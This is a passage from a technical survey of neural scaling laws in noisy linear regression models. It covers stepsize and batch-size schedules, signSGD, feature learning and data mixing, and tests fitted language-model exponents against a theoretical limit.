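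The exact shape matters less. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* shows that any schedule ending like (1 − t/N)^p reaches the optimal rate if p > a − 1 and the peak is well tuned. Linear decay (p = 1) therefore suffices for a < 2, and cosine decay (p = 2 near the end) for a < 3. For steeper spectra, these schedules fall too slowly at the end, and the formula gives a noise term of order σ²u^(1/(p+1))/N. In simulations with a = b = 5, cosine decay followed this slower rate.

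The theory also predicts that, as runs get longer, the best peak stepsize should stay constant for a hard target and fall for an easy one, which suggests a test for real networks. Bordelon and Mori found that it stayed constant for image classifiers on CIFAR-5M, given enough decay at the end, and fell for small GPT-2-style language models. By that test language modelling is easy, but Li and colleagues computed a WSD-like optimal schedule, which is the pattern for a hard target. The two results come from different models, and the theory does not determine which pattern appears when b is close to a.

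### When the end of training is not fixed

All of these schedules require knowing N in advance, but developers who keep adding data do not know it. A cosine schedule tuned for a long run also performs poorly if training stops early. Averaging the iterates removes noise without decaying the stepsize, so the stepsize need not depend on N.

In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) work out when SGD can achieve the best exponent without fixing the stopping time in advance. For b ≤ a, earlier work had shown that a constant stepsize with tail averaging gives the best one-pass rate at any stopping time. For a < b ≤ 2a, they prove that tail-averaged SGD with stepsizes proportional to t^(−(1−a/b)) reaches the minimax rate, up to logarithms. This is the tail-averaging counterpart of Dieuleveut and Bach's result on shrinking stepsizes. Their general bound covers arbitrary spectra,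 assuming Gaussian inputs and a bounded signal-to-noise ratio.

Their language-model experiments are the more novel part. They trained models of 150 and 300 million parameters on up to 106 billion tokens, respectively 32 and 16 times the usual "Chinchilla" budget of about 20 tokens per parameter. The baseline was strong because it used a separate cosine run, with its own tuned stepsize, for each training length. They compared it with single long runs that used either a constant stepsize or one falling roughly like 1/√t. Each long run kept an exponential moving average with a half-life of 4% of the steps so far.

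They chose the settings at four times the Chinchilla budget and left them unchanged. For the smaller model, the validation loss then stayed within 0.0051 of the cosine runs when the stepsize was constant, and within 0.0041 when it decayed. For the larger model, both runs beat cosine at every length tested from four times the budget onward. At the Chinchilla budget itself, the same settings did worse than cosine.

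A further test supports the noise explanation. Raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 makes gradients much less noisy, so there should be less reason to decay the stepsize. At the larger batch size, the constant stepsize with averaging generally beat cosine beyond the smallest budget, and also beat the 1/√t schedule. Meterez and colleagues used AdamW without weight decay throughout, and caution that weight decay or much larger models could change the ranking.

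### When should the batch grow?

A larger batch reduces the noise in each step but uses up more samples. Let κ_t = γ_t²K(u − u_t) be the influence of step t, meaning how much of its noise would reach the final error at batch size 1. For a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of samples, minimising Σ κ_t/B_t gives

B_t ∝ √κ_t.

*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, May 2026) gives a batch-size rule for both one-pass and multi-pass SGD. With a constant stepsize, the last steps have the most influence, so the batch size should grow towards the end of training, in proportion to (remaining steps)^(−(1−1/(2a))).

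Wang and colleagues had found the same growth law for a constant stepsize in February, in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, where they also optimised the number of steps. For easy targets, the batch should grow throughout training, which then takes about N^(a/b) steps and has the same error rate. For a = 2, b = 2.5 and N = 1,000,000, that is about 63,000 steps instead of a million. For hard targets, SGD needs as many steps as possible to learn the signal, so the batch should stay at its minimum and grow only near the end.

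Practical schedules often change the batch size only once or a few times. With two fixed sizes, the theoretically optimal schedule for easy targets uses the large one throughout. For hard targets, it starts with the small one and switches to the large one for only the last N^(−(a−b)/(2a−1)) of the data, the same fraction as for the stepsize decay.

Delaying the switch to a large batch is safe because the run catches up quickly. Just before the switch, a small-batch run and a large-batch run have taken the same number of steps and learned the same signal, so they differ only in noise. After δ more steps, that difference has shrunk in proportion to δ^(−(1−1/a)). A run that spends t steps at the small batch size needs at most t^((b−1)/(a−1)) steps to catch up, up to constants. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 1,000 steps. For easy targets the exponent exceeds 1, and the run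 may not catch up in time.

Wang and colleagues observed fast catch-up in language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Switching batch size late worked better than switching early or keeping it constant. In one series of runs, the best time to switch was after about 70% of the tokens. For a model with 50 million parameters, the number of tokens left after the best switch followed a power law in the total number of tokens, as predicted, but the totals ranged only from 1.3 to 5 billion.

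If the stepsize decays, large batches at the end can be the wrong choice. The factor γ_t² makes the last steps unimportant, and the influence peaks near the end of the constant phase. Chen and colleagues prove that under WSD, with constant fractions of the run for each phase, T steps give an error in excess of σ² of order

M^(−(b−1)) + (γT)^(−(b−1)/a) + (log T/(T B_eff)) min(M, (γT/log T)^(1/a)),

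where 1/B_eff is the average of 1/B_t weighted by influence. This confirms the WSD law for SGD itself, without the continuous-time approximation, for Gaussian inputs and b < a + 1. For multi-pass SGD, the batch sizes affect only the fluctuation around gradient descent, which vanishes when every batch contains the full training set.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a = 2 and b = 1.5, the square-root rule reduced the one-pass variance error to 0.68 times that of a constant batch. A small-then-large schedule raised it to 1.5 times the constant-batch error. This does not contradict the case for late switching, because they fixed the number of steps, so starting with small batches did not allow more of them, and the decaying stepsize was already suppressing the late noise.

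### When sign-based updates beat SGD

Most language models are trained with Adam or related optimisers, which rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A simple stand-in is signSGD, which moves every weight by the same amount γ, with the direction set by the sign of its gradient.

Wang, Li and colleagues derived a functional scaling law for SignSGD with noisy labels in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (November 2026). Suppose each weight corresponds to one eigenvector v_i of H, with eigenvalue λ_i. The gradient along v_i then has a mean proportional to λ_i and noise with a standard deviation proportional to √λ_i. When the noise dominates, the average sign is proportional to the mean divided by the standard deviation. SignSGD therefore reduces the error at a rate proportional to √λ_i instead of λ_i, as if the spectral exponent were a/2.

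Slow directions benefit, but they also receive as much noise as fast ones, because every update has the same size. The unlearned signal falls like u^(−2(b−1)/a), where u now includes a factor √B, and the forgetting kernel like v^(−(2−2/a)). So signSGD learns faster than SGD and forgets noise more slowly. With a tuned schedule and a batch size of 1, the data exponents are:

| Target | SGD | SignSGD |
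|---|---|---|
| b ≥ a | (b−1)/b | (b−1)/b |
| a/2 ≤ b < a | (b−1)/a | (b−1)/b |
| b < a/2 | (b−1)/a | 2(b−1)/a |

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, signSGD raises the exponent from 1/4 to 1/3 in a single pass, the same improvement that SGD gets from reusing data. On easy targets, the two methods have the same exponent, but signSGD can use larger batches. For b < 1.5a, it needs about N^(a/(2b)) steps, while SGD needs about N^(a/b). At a = 2, b = 2.5 and a million samples, that is 250 steps instead of 63,000, ignoring constants.

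Both assumptions about the gradients are necessary. In simulations, signSGD's advantage weakened when the inputs were rotated so that each weight mixed several eigenvectors, a change that makes no difference to SGD. Noise of equal strength in all directions weakened it too. The theorem also relies on a continuous-time model with Gaussian gradient noise.

A random sketch is an extreme case of such mixing, and Kim and colleagues had studied signSGD in that setting in March, without label noise. With a random sketch, taking signs mostly rescales all the updates by a common factor. Unlike SGD's steps, signSGD's don't shrink as the loss falls. This speeds up learning but leaves a noise floor, so the stepsize has to shrink as the model grows.

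For a > 1 and constant stepsizes, signSGD has a better exponent in compute C than SGD only for very easy targets (b > 2a), where scattering by the random inputs limits SGD. With a = 2 and b ≥ 5, signSGD's error falls like C^(−0.8) and SGD's like C^(−0.75). The exponents are equal for b ≤ 2a, but a WSD schedule gives signSGD a better exponent on some harder targets. At a = 2 and b = 1.5, signSGD's exponent with this schedule is at least 0.19, compared with 0.17 for SGD.

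The two papers therefore find signSGD's advantage under different conditions, so anyone claiming that it "scales better" needs to specify the label noise, the coordinates and the resource. Both papers use heuristic arguments to extend their laws to Adam. Kim and colleagues measured exponents for Adam that agree with their signSGD theory. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.1 billion parameters and fitted their law at batch sizes of 64 and 128. The fitted law predicted the loss curve at 256 well for both optimisers.

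### What acceleration changes

Momentum adds part of the previous update to the next one. With exact gradients, Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent learns directions with eigenvalues down to about 1/t² in t steps, while ordinary gradient descent reaches only about 1/t. On a power-law spectrum, it therefore learns about t^(2/a) directions instead of t^(1/a). Adding momentum to SGD does not automatically give the same speedup, because momentum also accumulates the gradient noise.

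For noisy labels, Bordelon and Mori report that an optimised momentum schedule improves the exponent on hard targets. For noiseless labels, Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ferbach and colleagues, who adapted Nesterov's momentum to the model's dimension and obtained a better scaling law than SGD for a > 1. When labels are noisy and b ≥ a, tuned SGD can already reach the minimax exponent, so acceleration cannot improve the worst-case rate in N, though it can reduce the constants or the number of sequential steps.

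## How far do the linear results describe neural networks?

In the linear theory, the spectral exponent a and the source exponent b determine every scaling exponent. For a language model, researchers usually know neither, so they fit the model-size exponent a₁ and the data exponent a₂ directly to measured losses. Both a₁ and a₂ should depend on the same b, so researchers can test the relation between them.

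### A test on fitted exponents

For hard targets (b ≤ a), the one-pass scaling law has a₁ = b − 1 and a₂ = (b − 1)/a. Since a is at least b, and b = 1 + a₁,

a₂ ≤ a₁/(1 + a₁).

With noisy labels, no method can guarantee an exponent a₂ above the minimax value (b − 1)/b. For easy targets (a < b < a + 1), a tuned stepsize attains this value. Repeated passes and signSGD raise a₂ on hard targets, but the same limit applies to them.

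Lin and colleagues quote fitted exponents for language models but do not compare them with this limit, so the comparison below is a new, unpublished calculation. The best-known fit is from the "Chinchilla" paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of those data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to two grids of training runs, Farseer and SK-Grid, using either the full grid or only its edges, which take less compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted it to two-layer transformers.

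| Fit | a₁ | a₂ | Limit on a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |
| Farseer, full grid | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Farseer, cheap runs | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| SK-Grid, cheap runs | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.365 | 0.503 | 0.267 |

Six of the seven fits exceed the limit. The exception fits its data poorly, with an average error of 2.5% inside the grid, compared with 0.8% for the full Farseer fit. The 2022 exponents are also unreliable, because the fitting program stopped before it had converged. In the refit, both exponents have standard errors of 0.02, and a₂ exceeds the limit by about 0.11, which is roughly three and a half standard errors even if the errors in the two exponents combine in the least favourable way. With ten times as much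 data, the data term shrinks by a factor of 2.3 in the refit, compared with at most 1.8 under the linear limit.

The same conflict appears in how the best model size grows with compute C. Under the fitted formula, it grows like C to the power a₂/(a₁ + a₂). The limit on a₂ makes this power at most 1/(2 + a₁), so under the linear theory, data should always grow faster than the model. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both at the same rate, which corresponds to a power of 1/2, and two of their three methods support this directly. One of those two fits parabolas to runs with equal compute, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic biases in that procedure. On the Farseer grid, Videau and colleagues estimated the best ratio from the slopes of the loss surface, without assuming a formula. Their estimate implies that the model should grow like C^0.57, which is even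 further from the linear prediction.

### How far can one trust the fits?

Standard errors understate the uncertainty in these exponents. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other parameter values that fit the same runs at least as well as those found by the usual procedure. On four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, the predictions of such fits for the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation. But in a synthetic example, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting loss still differed by a factor of 75.

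A scaling-law fit also depends on which training runs it uses. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and data grow together, and the fit cannot fully separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines this problem.

The formula itself may also be wrong. If model size and data contributed separate terms, the benefit of extra data would not depend on model size, but Videau and colleagues found that it does. They propose

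(A/M^α + B/N^β)^k + E,

and on their two grids k comes out between 0.31 and 0.45 instead of 1. On the full grids, this formula's errors are smaller than the additive formula's, both inside the grid and beyond it.

That result does not contradict the linear theorem, because the theorem determines the error only up to a constant factor. For k below 1, the coupled expression differs from the sum A^k/M^(kα) + B^k/N^(kβ) by a factor of at most 2^(1−k), or about 1.6 here. For the same reason, the additive shape of the Chinchilla formula is weak evidence for the theory.

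The exponents to test are now kα and kβ. For the full SK-Grid they are 0.23 and 0.20, against a limit of 0.18, and the gap is small enough to be fitting error. For the full Farseer grid they are 0.13 and 0.16, against a limit of 0.12. But the runs are too small to separate k from the loss floor E, so these numbers are uncertain too.

### What would a violation mean?

If the excess is real, at least one assumption of the noisy linear model must fail for language models. The optimiser alone cannot explain the excess, because the limit applies to every optimiser. Three other assumptions are easy to check against the numbers.

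With noiseless labels, one-pass SGD gives a₂ = (b − 1)/a even for easy targets, so a₂ only has to be smaller than a₁. The 2022 fit satisfies this condition, and the refit violates it by less than one standard error. But text is very noisy, because the same context can have many continuations. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the refit gives a loss floor of 1.82, and more scale could remove only about 0.16 of loss above it.

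The theory measures model size by M, the number of features. In a wide network whose features barely change during training, each parameter contributes one feature, so M is the parameter count. If M were the network's width instead, the parameter count would grow like M² at fixed depth, and the limit would become 2a₁/(1 + 2a₁). This is 0.41 for the refit, above the measured 0.37, and 0.42 for the two-layer transformers, still below their 0.50. Smaller differences in how parameters are counted hardly matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fit barely changes under three ways of counting the Chinchilla models' parameters.

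The minimax exponent assumes that only the power-law decay rate of the target's signal is known. A network that exploits other structure in the data could do better, and learned features might help it do so.

### When the features are learned

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds feature learning to the sketched linear model. The network starts with M random combinations of the inputs, but training can now change the weights of the inputs in those combinations. The labels are noiseless.

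For easier targets (b > a + 1), learning the features lowers the error without changing its exponent. For b < a + 1, fitting the target requires ever larger output weights. These speed up the learning of the features, so the network behaves as if its stepsize kept growing. If the error falls like t^(−χ), the analysis shows that this effective stepsize grows like t^(1−χ). After t steps, the network has then learned as much as a fixed-feature model would in about t^(2−χ) steps. Substituting this into the usual law for the unlearned signal gives

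χ = (2 − χ)(b − 1)/a, and therefore χ = 2(b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the data exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so the error at a million samples falls from 0.03 to 0.004, ignoring constants. The model-size exponent stays at b − 1, because the network can only reweight the features it started with.

Bordelon and colleagues derived this with mean-field equations and heuristic approximations, then tested it on ordinary nonlinear networks. Networks of depth 4 and width 512, trained on functions on a circle, followed the predicted exponents closely. So did networks trained on a version of MNIST enlarged with generated images. On CIFAR-5M, a similarly enlarged set of photographs, the error followed the prediction at first, then fell faster than predicted. Real networks can therefore improve on their initial features in ways that this model leaves out.

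The new exponent would be consistent with the Chinchilla refit, with a ≈ 1.55 and b ≈ 1.35, but it assumes clean labels. With noisy labels, the minimax limit applies to this network as to any other learner, so the data exponent cannot stay above (b − 1)/b, which is 0.26 here. Reweighting the initial features therefore cannot fully explain the excess.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem that fixed linear features cannot describe. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so the covariance spectrum has no head or tail. The target is a weighted sum of many neurons, each applying the same even function to one direction of the input. Linear regression on the inputs would learn nothing, because an even function of a symmetric input is uncorrelated with that input.

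A two-layer network trained by one-pass SGD learns each of these neurons abruptly, after a delay that depends on the neuron's weight. When the weights follow a power law, the jumps add up to a smooth power law in samples, steps and network size. The curve resembles the one in linear regression, where SGD learns one eigendirection after another, but here the power law comes from the target instead of the input covariance.

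### Cross-entropy instead of squared error

Language models predict probabilities for the next token and are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces squared error with this loss in the sketched model. A linear teacher assigns a score to each class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the labels are drawn at random from those probabilities. The student trains by gradient descent on all N samples at once.

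When the inputs are Gaussian, b < a + 1 and the number of classes is fixed, the excess cross-entropy follows the data-reuse law for squared error, up to constants and without SGD's fluctuation error. Cross-entropy is approximately quadratic in the scores near its minimum, so the same eigenvalues control learning. The best choice of model size and training time again gives a rate of N^(−(b−1)/b). In simulations with three classes, a = 1.5 and b = 1.8, the fitted exponent was 0.419 and the predicted exponent was 0.444. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy therefore doesn't change the limit on a₂, at least in this setting.

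The exponent depends on the metric. The student's excess classification error falls as fast as its cross-entropy, but the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher falls only as the square root of the cross-entropy. Most disagreements occur where the teacher assigns nearly equal probabilities to two classes, so they reduce accuracy only slightly.

The proof requires M to be much smaller than N, which excludes models with more weights than samples. It also assumes a fixed number of classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens with very unequal frequencies. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which softmax produces power laws by itself. Liu and colleagues, for example, find that when the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3 even without a power-law spectrum, so an exponent near 1/3 in a language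 model is poor evidence about its spectrum.

### Are the spectra really power laws?

The spectrum of a network's initial features can be calculated for simple inputs and measured on real data. For functions on a circle, the eigenvalues of a wide network with ReLU activations fall like i^(−2), and they fall faster with smoother activations. For image data sets, Bordelon and colleagues report that measured spectra and targets usually satisfy b < a + 1. The earlier estimates for MNIST agree. The scaling-law theorem covers this range, but feature learning also changes the exponents there, so the measured initial spectrum need not predict how a trained network scales.

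None of the language fits in the table comes with an independent measurement of a and b. The theory can accommodate a pair of exponents that satisfies the limit, but it does not predict the pair without that measurement.

Barkeshli and colleagues question whether power-law scaling requires power-law data. They generated sequences by random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, choosing uniformly among the current node's edges at each step. Neither the node frequencies nor the graph's spectrum follows a power law. Still, the losses of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node fell like power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 in model size and 0.75 in data. Power laws fitted the curves better than exponentials did, with mean squared errors about 7 times smaller for model size and about 24 times smaller for data.

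The experiment shows that a power law in the loss doesn't imply a power law in the data. The transformers may still have learned features with a power-law spectrum, which the experiment did not measure. When the same group trained models on increasingly realistic imitations of language, the model-size exponent fell from 0.98 for word-pair statistics to about 0.5, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. So the structure of the data affects the exponents, even if it isn't needed for a power law.

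### What the linear model gets right

The linear theory may help explain why training choices matter even if it gets the scaling exponents of neural networks wrong. Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow clean scaling laws because training for only one or a few passes over the data leaves them underfitted, which keeps the variance error small. The simple law breaks down when the data is repeated many times, which is consistent with this conjecture. Li and colleagues also used a scaling law for linear models to compute a learning-rate schedule, which beat three standard schedules on a language model.

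Data mixing is another practical test. Developers must decide what share of the training text should come from code, books, web pages and other sources, and testing many mixtures at full scale is too expensive. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) extends the linear model to several domains. The paper assumes the domains share their most common skills but differ in their rare ones, whose frequencies follow a separate power law in each domain.

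The rare skills then compete for the model's limited capacity. In the simplest version, a model that learns the x_i most common specialised skills of domain i has a remaining loss of c_i/x_i^(b_i) in that domain, and training divides the capacity to minimise the weighted total loss. If two domains have equal constants and b_i = 1, each receives capacity proportional to the square root of its share of the data. Moving from an even split to 80% and 20% then reduces the smaller domain's capacity from a half to a third of the total, which raises its remaining loss by 50%. The linear regression version adds noise that shrinks as a skill appears more often in the training data, and this favours giving more data to domains that are harder to learn.

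Dai and Zheng fitted the constants to small training runs and used them to choose mixtures for larger models and data sets. These mixtures performed well at the larger scale, and the formula fitted the measured losses more accurately than existing empirical laws, with far fewer free parameters. Although real domains share some rare skills, the fit stayed accurate in a synthetic test when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped. The results support the proposed competition for capacity, but they do not show that language has the assumed spectrum, because the constants were fitted to measured losses.
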